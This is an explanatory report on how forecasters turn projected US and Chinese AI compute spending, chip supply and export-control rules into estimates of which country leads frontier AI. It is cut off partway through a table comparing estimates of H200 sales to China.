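# Projected US and Chinese compute spending in forecasts of which country leads frontier AI

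## How a forecast gets from spending to national leadership

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, known as frontier models. Forecasts of which country will lead over the next few years are usually based on compute, the computing power companies have to train and run models. A developer with more compute can train larger models, test more ideas before committing to one, and serve more users. Large listed companies announce investment plans in advance, so forecasters use planned spending to estimate future compute.

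Forecasters can agree on every spending figure and still disagree about which country will lead, because getting from spending to leadership takes a chain of estimates. They have to estimate what part of the investment goes into AI chips, how much compute a dollar buys, whether enough chips are available to buy, and how many more arrive through smuggling or rental. They also have to estimate what share of the total one developer can use, how much of that share goes into training, and how large a lead results. Most of these estimates are multiplied together, so an error of a factor of two in one usually makes the final comparison wrong by a factor of two.

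### From investment plans to a quantity of compute

The starting figure is capital expenditure (capex), the money companies spend on long-lived assets, which here are mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet in the United States, or Alibaba and Tencent in China.

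Only part of capex buys AI hardware. To estimate that part of each American company's announced budget, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the computing supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with the share that went to AI servers the year before and raises it to allow for growing interest in AI. The shares differed widely among these companies, so applying an American share to a Chinese company requires an assumption, often a large one.

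Analysts divide spending on chips by a price to get the quantity bought. Because chips vary too much in performance to count individually, analysts measure this quantity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the arithmetic performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, explains the method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides a chip's peak number of eight-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

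The H100e unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Serving a finished model to users depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, so a comparison in H100e is a better guide to training than to serving. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but the article rates it as arguably stronger than an H100 at serving.

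Buyers also pay different prices per H100e. Google gets more for its money by designing its own chips, while Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin on its chips, which account for most of the industry's hardware spending. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. An Ascend chip may cost less than an Nvidia chip but more per unit of computation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that a developer that makes up for weaker chips by using more of them also faces higher electricity bills and a harder engineering problem.

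A year's capex buys the compute flow, the computing power added in that year. The compute stock is all the AI computing power in place at a given date, including what earlier years' money bought. Forecasts that compare flows will therefore show a change in spending long before forecasts that compare stocks. Spending also takes time to add computing power, because a chip that Nvidia has sold may not yet be installed in a data centre. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses that figure to estimate how many of the chips sold are running.

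### Why money may not buy the chips

An AI chip needs three things that few companies can supply: a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The logic die does the arithmetic. Making it depends on lithography, in which machines print circuit patterns onto a wafer, and finer patterns fit more transistors in the same area. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two over a base of very dense wiring. A shortage of any one caps the number of finished chips, however much buyers spend. Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit world production through 2027. Epoch AI finds that HBM is the tightest limit for Huawei.

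Export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict what companies may sell to China, act at several points along this chain:

- Limits on lithography machines leave SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, with older equipment. It can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but that slows production and raises its cost.
- Controls that took effect in December 2024 restrict foreign HBM, so Chinese chip designers have had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling and a young domestic industry.
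- Rules on finished chips date from October 2022. Nvidia answered with versions for China that had slower networking and nearly the same arithmetic, and the US government closed that route a year later.

Export controls affect a forecast by raising the price per H100-equivalent of compute and by limiting the quantity a buyer can get. The quantity limit matters more in the calculation because a buyer who has reached it can't get more compute by spending more. A shortage of money also limits compute. In written testimony to a US House committee, the China analyst Kyle Chan attributes Chinese labs' lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital.

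Relaxing export controls can reduce US compute as well as increase China's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes this point in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report on the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and H200. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM), logic dies and packaging are scarce, every chip Nvidia makes for a Chinese customer uses capacity that could have gone into a newer chip for an American one.

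Next the forecaster adds the compute that China gets by other routes. ChinaTalk's national total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips, and remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad. Rent is normally a running cost, so it does not appear in the Chinese company's capex, while the purchase of the chips appears in the budget of whoever owns the data centre. American customers may also be able to rent the same chips, in which case a careless count credits them to both countries. Smuggled chips do not appear in company accounts, and estimates of smuggling rest on simulations with very wide ranges.

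### From a national total to one developer's model

A compute ratio is American compute divided by Chinese compute, and its meaning depends on whether it compares countries, leading labs or single projects. Concentration, the share of a country's compute that one developer or national project can use, links the national ratio to the other two. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strength in AI depends on the compute gathered in a single project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that national totals "are not what matter". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers a lead in time directly from the ratio of national totals, which works only if concentration is about the same in both countries.

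The compute a developer owns is a poor guide to what it can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, whereas Google owns a great deal that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, doesn't use, because Google rents it to customers or needs it for other products. It can also be unclear which developer is using a chip. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) discusses whether those chips should count as OpenAI's. There is good reason to leave them out of a forecast of who trains the best model, because OpenAI may be unable to move them to research.

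A developer then divides its compute among several jobs. Frontier training compute is the part used to train the most capable models rather than serve them to users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, the runs that produced finished models used less than half of research and development compute. The rest went to other work, such as experiments and generating training data.

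A follower that can see which ideas worked elsewhere may be able to skip many of the failed experiments. It can read publications, hear rumours, or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings in how the three companies divided their budgets, and found them at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai. The evidence is weak, because the comparison covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

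Better algorithms also let a developer get more from the same chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so a developer with half as many chips as its rival but algorithms twice as efficient has the same effective compute. If developers in both countries learn of new methods quickly, their gains are about the same, and the ratio of their effective compute is close to the ratio of their physical compute.

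The forecast's final output is the lead, the number of months before the follower's best model matches what the leader's best model can do now. Converting a compute ratio into months requires an assumption about growth. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is a year behind if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, and much further behind if it grows slowly.

### An invented example

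Suppose companies in country A invest $500 billion in a year and companies in country B invest $100 billion. Each country puts half of that into AI chips. Neither owned any chips before, so the chips bought that year are all the chips each country has. At $25,000 per H100e, A gets 10 million H100e and B gets 2 million, so the ratio is 5 to 1 for both compute and spending. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the earlier changes in place.

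| Assumption | A's compute (H100e) | B's compute (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pay the same price and can buy freely | 10 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
| B pays $50,000 per H100e | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| B can obtain only half the chips it can afford | 10 million | 500,000 | 20 to 1 |
| Leading developer in each country, with 20% of the national total | 2 million | 100,000 | 20 to 1 |
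| B pools 80% of its chips in one project | 2 million | 400,000 | 5 to 1 |

In the third row, B has spent $25 billion and has $25 billion left over. It would get the same number of chips if its chip budget were doubled or halved, so a forecaster who revises B's spending in that situation should not revise the compute ratio. Renting 500,000 H100e abroad, however, would double B's national total and bring the ratio back to 10 to 1.

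The ratio returns to 5 to 1 in the last row because B has four times A's concentration, which happens to cancel the fourfold loss from price and supply. The ratio doesn't show that pooling leaves all the other companies in B with 100,000 H100e to share, while the rest of A has 8 million.

A follower can rely for some time on chips it bought before the ceiling took effect, so its total compute falls behind more slowly than its new purchases do. If A had started the year with 10 million H100e and B with 2 million, they would end it with 20 million and 2.5 million, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though A added 20 times as much compute as B that year. After another year of the same purchases, the ratio would be 10 to 1.

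### Where the forecasts part

Forecasters of the US-China AI contest broadly hold one of three views. Some expect the United States to keep its compute lead through 2028. They give most weight to the early steps between spending and leadership, where American companies spend more and Chinese factories cannot make up the difference. They doubt that pooling compute would be enough to change the result.

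Others think that export controls decide how large the lead will be. They disagree with the first group about the supply step. If Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get, a US government decision about which chips Nvidia may sell them changes the ratio of US to Chinese compute more than any Chinese budget does.

A third group holds that China can catch up while spending less. Its members can accept a large gap in national spending because their case rests on the later steps of the forecast. They argue that one well-supplied Chinese developer might need far less compute than the national ratio suggests if it learns from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines this kind of learning and suggests that it is probably not enough to close the gap.

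Forecasters disagree partly about what it means to lead. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones, which is a tie if the lead is measured by how many months one country's models are ahead of the other's. He also predicted that the United States would keep far more total compute, which he thought mattered more because it determines how widely a country can use AI.

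## The view that the United States keeps its compute lead through 2028

The fullest case for a lasting American lead comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the best Chinese developer stays three to six months behind the best American one through 2028. Many readers thought this underrated China. The group replied in the essay *Why America Wins* that the country with more compute wins, and that China can't get enough chips in time. Dean's *Compute Forecast* of April 2025 gives the detailed numbers, estimating the world's supply of AI chips and dividing it among companies and countries.

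### A tenfold increase in world supply

Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly increase in chip efficiency (computing power per unit of chip area) by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in chip production (total area of chips made).

The efficiency rate continues a trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, a chip due to be in wide use by 2027, to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100. Rubin uses about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area rises 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

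The production rate depends on packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Logic dies were not scarce, because AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Dean expected manufacturers to double their packaging and HBM lines every year. He also expected each new generation of chips to be harder to package and to need taller stacks of memory, so he divided the annual growth factor of 2 by 1.2 to get roughly 1.65.

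| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute in the year (H100e) | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at the end of the year (H100e) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Cost per H100e | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| AI data-centre spending | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

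For 2026, Dean expected factories to make the equivalent of 16 million H100-sized chips, each with 1.64 times the computing power of an H100. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 25 million H100e in the table.

In this model, factory output determines the total supply of compute, and buyers compete for shares of it. This favours the United States because American companies have larger budgets, and because TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, so the US government can influence who may buy its chips.

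### Why China's share is 12 per cent in one place and 15 in another

Dean estimated that China had about 12 per cent of world compute and would keep roughly that share through 2027. His estimate started from the share owned by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which was about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. He expected their share to fall to 8 per cent by the end of 2027, because export controls would make chips slightly harder to get and Chinese factories would make up only part of the loss.

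Chinese developers use more compute than Chinese companies own. Dean assumed that these developers used everything the four companies had, plus half of what belonged to owners outside China and the United States. Much of that compute was in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thought Chinese companies were probably using it there or smuggling it home. On these assumptions, China's share in late 2024 was 14 per cent.

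*Why America Wins* gives the United States 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China about 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain why its figure for China is higher than Dean's 12 per cent. The most likely reason is that it counts the chips each country uses, a measure that brings Dean's own estimate to 14 per cent. The essay also cites a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers, apparently *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), as agreeing with its figures. That paper found 75 per cent of computing performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but it records where the machines are and warns that this doesn't settle who uses them.

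If the US share is 75 per cent, the US-to-China ratio is about 6 to 1 with a Chinese share of 12 per cent and 5 to 1 with a Chinese share of 15 per cent.

### From a fivefold gap to a lead of months

The AI Futures Project points to the concentration of compute to explain why a fivefold gap would produce a lead of only three to six months, which seems short for a gap that large. In 2025, many companies divided up the chips in both countries and used a good part of them for things other than frontier models. It estimates that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent.

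In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon has two-thirds of its compute, or 10 per cent of the world total, in a single national project. American compute stays divided among rival companies, although the leading one grows to 15 or 20 per cent of the world total. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project. Dean's own figures for China are slightly higher, with 12 per cent of world compute going to frontier development there by the end of 2027.

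The essay doesn't show how it converts this ratio into months, but the two are consistent. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year. At that rate, a developer with two-thirds of the leader's compute would be about four months behind, one with half about seven months, and one with a fifth about sixteen months (this report's calculation). So most of the difference between a lead of over a year and a lead of a few months comes from the assumption that China pools its chips and the United States doesn't.

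The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative. It assumes that the United States keeps enforcing export controls poorly, that China pools nearly all its compute while the United States pools hardly any, and that China does most of this pooling by 2027. The group argues that the American lead widens if any of these assumptions is wrong. American pooling would make the largest difference. By simple arithmetic, if the United States also put two-thirds of its compute into one project, that project would have half the world's compute and the ratio would return to 5 to 1. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100e. In Dean's forecast, the leading company averages 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027.

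But one of the assumptions could be more conservative. If China pooled its entire 15 per cent of world compute in one project, that project would match an American leader that had also reached 15 per cent. China is unlikely to go that far, because that would leave its other companies without chips. Still, if any pooling is possible, the size of the American lead depends heavily on how much compute the largest American company can get.

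### Why the gap should last until 2028

Because the world's compute is growing fast, China's stock has to grow from about 1 million H100e in 2024 to 12 million in 2027 just to stay at 12 per cent of the total (arithmetic). Dean thought smuggling and domestic production would be enough for that. The AI Futures Project argues that they wouldn't be enough to raise China's share, since Chinese factories would still be catching up with TSMC in 2027 and 2028.

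The group cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also tentatively estimates that export controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent. If Chinese companies would pay American prices without the controls, these figures imply that American companies add 6.4 times as much compute a year as Chinese ones. If the rest of the world gets 10 per cent of new compute, China would get about 12 per cent (arithmetic). This is close to Dean's figure and supports the group's conclusion that the gap would stay about the same size.

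Critics of the scenario pointed to China's engineers and its electricity. China graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, and the AI Futures Project grants, for the sake of argument, that it has two to four times the talent. But the group argues that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra researchers soon have too few chips to work with. In its model of AI research, a workforce a thousand times larger, made up of AI systems as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times. If that is right, two to four times the talent makes little difference. However, the result comes from the group's own model, so it is not independent evidence that compute limits research this much.

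The group adds that algorithms leak from one company to another, which it gives as a reason China can't build a large advantage in them. Leaks also help whoever is behind, so they would make it harder for the United States to turn extra compute into a long lead.

Electricity matters less over this period because a company needs chips before it needs power for them. Dean projected that AI data centres in the United States would need about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027, roughly 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies can get this much power. It expects China's advantages in power and manufacturing to matter more in the 2030s.

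### How the forecast has done on spending and supply

Companies have spent more than Dean expected. He forecast AI data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion a year. The gap between the two countries also looks wider than the fourfold gap in his essay. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of public reports, cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion for five American hyperscalers and $102 billion for four Chinese companies. The ratio is about 7.5 to 1, although these totals also include spending on things other than AI chips.

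The world's stock of compute has grown to roughly what Dean forecast, but from a lower starting point. He forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in the database of chip sales it published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies it started near 5 million. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to roughly double.

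Growth since then has stayed above his 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports growth of 2.6 times over a year, and the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a stock of 15 million would reach 39 million at the end of 2026, close to the forecast's 40 million (arithmetic).

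These figures suggest that buyers got about as much compute as Dean expected but paid far more for it. Adding 24 million H100e in a year for close to $1 trillion works out at about $40,000 each, including the buildings, while his figures for 2026 imply $24,000. The comparison is rough because companies pay for data centres well before they use them, but it is consistent with other reporting. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip production became a binding constraint in 2026 and warns of rising chip costs. Someone who had predicted the spending correctly in 2025 and then used Dean's prices would have expected about 40 million new H100e in 2026, far more than the factories could make.

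The leading American developer has also grown roughly as Dean forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, the latter about 11 per cent of a world stock of 15 million. Dean's forecast for around the end of 2025 gave the leader 9 per cent of 18 million, or 1.6 million (arithmetic). He expected the leader's share to reach 18 per cent in late 2027, so the most demanding part of his forecast is still to come.

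In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it was extremely unsure. If the guess was right, the leading companies were using their new chips for other work, such as smaller training runs, experiments and serving users. More compute would then not lead to a larger frontier model, at least for a while.

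### How it has done on China

China's share is harder to check because the published estimates measure different things. Two come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and *Geopolitics of AI*. Another comes from *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI that draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's forecast and measures compute by the electricity it needs.

| What is counted | Date | China's share | Source |
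|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by four large Chinese companies | End of 2024 | 9% | Dean |
| Compute used by Chinese developers, including abroad | Late 2024 | 14% | Dean |
| Advanced AI chips | 2024 | 15% | AI Futures Project |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| New compute that ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips | Since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
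| Power capacity of AI compute | 2026 | About 11% | Europe 2031 |

The figure based on power is the least useful for this purpose because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031 notes that China's 11 per cent falls to about 5 per cent when measured in H100e.

Smuggling accounts for part of the difference between the two Epoch AI figures and Dean's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 4 per cent of a world stock of 15 million. Adding the 5 per cent that Chinese companies own gives 9 or 10 per cent, and chips that Chinese developers rent abroad would raise the share further. Dean's 12 per cent could therefore still be right as an estimate of what Chinese developers use, but the essay's 15 per cent now looks too high.

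The American share of new AI compute has risen since 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States. Banyan Hill, a publisher of investment newsletters, gives the yearly figures behind that average as 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

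The essay was wrong to forecast constant shares of compute, but the error strengthens its conclusion. The United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, whereas the essay put the national gap at 5 to 1. If China pooled two-thirds of a 10 per cent share, its national project would have just under 7 per cent of world compute. An American leader with 15 to 20 per cent would then have two to three times as much by simple arithmetic.

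The American advantage may be even wider in serving models to users. Epoch AI also measures how many requests the world's chips could handle at once when AI agents work through long documents or large amounts of code. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6 times. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of this serving capacity but only half of the peak computing power. A country with few Blackwell chips is therefore further behind in serving than its H100e total suggests.

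There is no sign that China began to pool its compute in 2026, as it does in the scenario. In October, Epoch AI still described six leading Chinese AI companies, each earning money from its own products. In November, it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government could pool chips in secret or across many sites, but it makes it unlikely that China has yet begun a national project on the scale of the forecast.

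The forecast appears to have been right about the size of the American lead. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress estimated it at about 6.5 months, close to the top of the predicted range. But if no Chinese developer had anything like 10 per cent of world compute, pooling can't explain why the lead was so short. Chinese developers must have stayed close in some other way, for example by learning from American models, and the essay's compute ratio doesn't account for that.

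### Later dates and a European version

The AI Futures Project has since revised its timing more than its view of compute. It found that AI progress in 2025, where it could be measured, ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, during 2027. Adjusting for the slower pace and for slower growth in training compute, the group now puts this transition in the period from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy rather than predicting one, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing decisive to delay it.

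The change of dates affects the argument even if every compute figure proves correct. *Why America Wins* claims that the United States will be ahead during the years that matter most, which it took to be 2027 and 2028. The group also wrote that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement did not improve. If the decisive years fall around 2030, the forecast can be right about 2028 without showing which country will lead in those years.

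The group's newer figures also show China gaining. According to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast, the AI Futures Project puts 87 per cent of global AI compute in the United States and 11 per cent in China in 2026, shifting to 84 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China by the end of the decade. These shares imply that the ratio of US to Chinese compute falls from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

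Europe 2031 accepts most of this but makes two changes, the first of which is slower growth. In 2025 the AI Futures Project projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from around 30 at the start of 2026, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031. Growth slows because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast assumes about 700 of them by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, so 370 is feasible but leaves little margin.

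Europe 2031 also allocates more compute to countries other than the United States and China, which have almost none in the AI Futures Project's figures. It counts the data centres that companies and governments have announced in those countries, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and about 21 gigawatts in Europe by 2031. The resulting shares are about 5 per cent for Europe, 11 per cent for the rest of the world, 15 per cent for China, and a little under 70 per cent for the United States. Some of the announced data centres outside the United States and China may belong to American companies or serve American developers, so American companies may have more compute to use than the share located in the United States.

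China's 15 per cent is again a share of power capacity. If Chinese chips remained as inefficient as they are now, it would amount to about 7 per cent of the world's computing power in H100e (arithmetic). Europe 2031 also considers a case in which Europe triples its share to 15 per cent. The United States loses about 9 percentage points and China loses 1.5, so the ratio of US to Chinese power capacity falls only slightly, from about 4.6 to 1 to 4.4 to 1 (arithmetic).

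## The view that export controls decide the size of the lead

The AI Futures Project assumed that the United States would continue to enforce its export controls poorly. Other analysts think the size of the American lead depends mainly on whether that assumption holds. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and the American AI developer Anthropic have argued for this view. They say China has the engineers, data and electricity to match the United States, but its main shortage is chips, so the lead depends on how many chips the US government lets China obtain.

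On this view, the spending gap is partly a result of the controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire wrote that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027. His main explanation is that Chinese companies can't get the chips for their data centres. If he is right, a forecaster who treats low Chinese spending and tight controls as separate reasons for an American lead is counting one cause twice. Anthropic agrees only in part, because it thinks Chinese labs also lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute.

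American spending also has a limited effect when chip factories are full. The Institute for Progress report *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites TSMC's chief executive as saying that demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times capacity. The three large makers of HBM had sold out for 2026. When supply is this tight, extra American money mostly raises the price of chips, whereas a licence to sell to China changes who gets them.

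### The chip rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export control rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces how changes to those rules up to September 2025 affected what Nvidia could sell in China.

| Date | What the US government did | Nvidia's main AI chip for China afterwards |
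|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100 and H100, and tools for making advanced chips | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM and more chipmaking tools | H20 |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from getting compute through other countries | H20 |
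| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20 | None as strong as the H20 |
| May 2025 | Announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | None as strong as the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | H20 |
| January 2026 | Opened the H200 to case-by-case licensing | H200, if BIS grants a licence |

The first rule, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered finished chips and also barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. But CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS admitted the rule still let China buy chips nearly as good for training as the best available.

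Poor enforcement can matter as much as a change in the rules. TSMC made about 3 million logic dies for Huawei, which ordered them through another Chinese company in breach of the controls. RAND estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s. That is about as much as the January 2026 rule would allow Nvidia to sell.

President Trump had announced that change of policy on 8 December 2025, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse any application to sell a chip as strong as the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a review of each application, on several conditions:

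- Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

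BIS still presumes it will refuse export licences for data centres that Chinese companies own abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the policy's conditions would block most or all sales if BIS applied them strictly, because memory is so scarce that an exporter could hardly certify that American supply would be unaffected. If BIS applied them loosely, they would stop very little, since it has few ways to prove a certificate false. IFP finds strong evidence that making new H200s for China would take capacity from American customers, but only weak evidence that selling existing stock would. The rule could therefore permit several hundred thousand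 chips or almost none, depending on how officials interpret it.

### How 3 million H200s compare with Chinese production

McGuire made his main calculation in December 2025, before the rule set a cap. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, or about 9 and 3 per cent of the computing power Nvidia would produce in those years. He considered these sales plausible because China had provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

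Like Epoch AI, he multiplied the number of chips by the calculations each can do per second, which the export rules call total processing performance. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but about the same arithmetic power, so 3 million H200s are about 3 million H100 equivalents.

For China's own production, he used the higher of his two estimates for Huawei, 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, to avoid exaggerating the effect of the H200s. Half of the 2026 chips would be Ascend 910Cs, which have 80 per cent of an H200's processing performance. The other half, and all of the 2027 chips, would be Ascend 950s. His percentages imply that a 950 has roughly half an H200's performance. The table converts his assumptions into H200 equivalents (arithmetic).

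| H200 equivalents | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production, high estimate | 1.3 million | 2.1 million |
| H200s from Nvidia | 3 million | 4.5 million |
| Total | 4.3 million | 6.6 million |

With the H200s, China would gain 4.3 million H200 equivalents in 2026. Huawei alone would produce less than half as much in 2027, so China couldn't match the 2026 gain by itself before 2028. Huawei plans to release its first chip stronger than the H200, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027, and McGuire expects it to be widely available in 2028. Huawei would match the gain that year if it made about 4 million of them, but a delay or lower output would push the date to 2029 or later. McGuire's production estimates end in 2027, so the date depends on how fast Huawei grows after that.

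The calculation may overstate Huawei's computing power, because DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only about 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice. But the assumed H200 sales are a larger share of total output than McGuire suggests. If 3 million H200s are 9 per cent of Nvidia's output, Nvidia alone would make about 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's growth rate implies only about 24 million for the whole world, and 3 million would be 12 per cent of that.

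Chinese companies' budgets could also limit the sales. IFP reports a price of about $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers. At that price, 3 million chips would cost $81 billion, about four-fifths of the total 2026 capex that Goldman Sachs projects for four large Chinese companies. Those companies would have to raise their budgets substantially to buy that many chips and build data centres for them. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth about $54 billion, by January 2026, which suggests that at least some would have raised their budgets.

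McGuire also calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the 2026 chips equally, each would get 750,000. Any one of them could then build a data centre with nearly three times the computing power of the largest one operating in late 2025, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

### What the January cap would allow

The rule made 3 million H200s in 2026 unlikely. McGuire estimated in January that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the 50 per cent cap would allow 1 million for China, and perhaps another million H100s. CNAS (2026) put the cap at almost 900,000 H200 equivalents. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used 890,000. All three still projected a large effect because they assumed China would make far fewer chips than in McGuire's high estimate.

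| Estimate | Chips sold to China | Comparison with China's 2026 supply without them | Implied supply without them, in H200 equivalents (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million | More than twice as much | 1.3 million |
| McGuire, January 2026 | 1 million | An increase of 250% | 400,000 |
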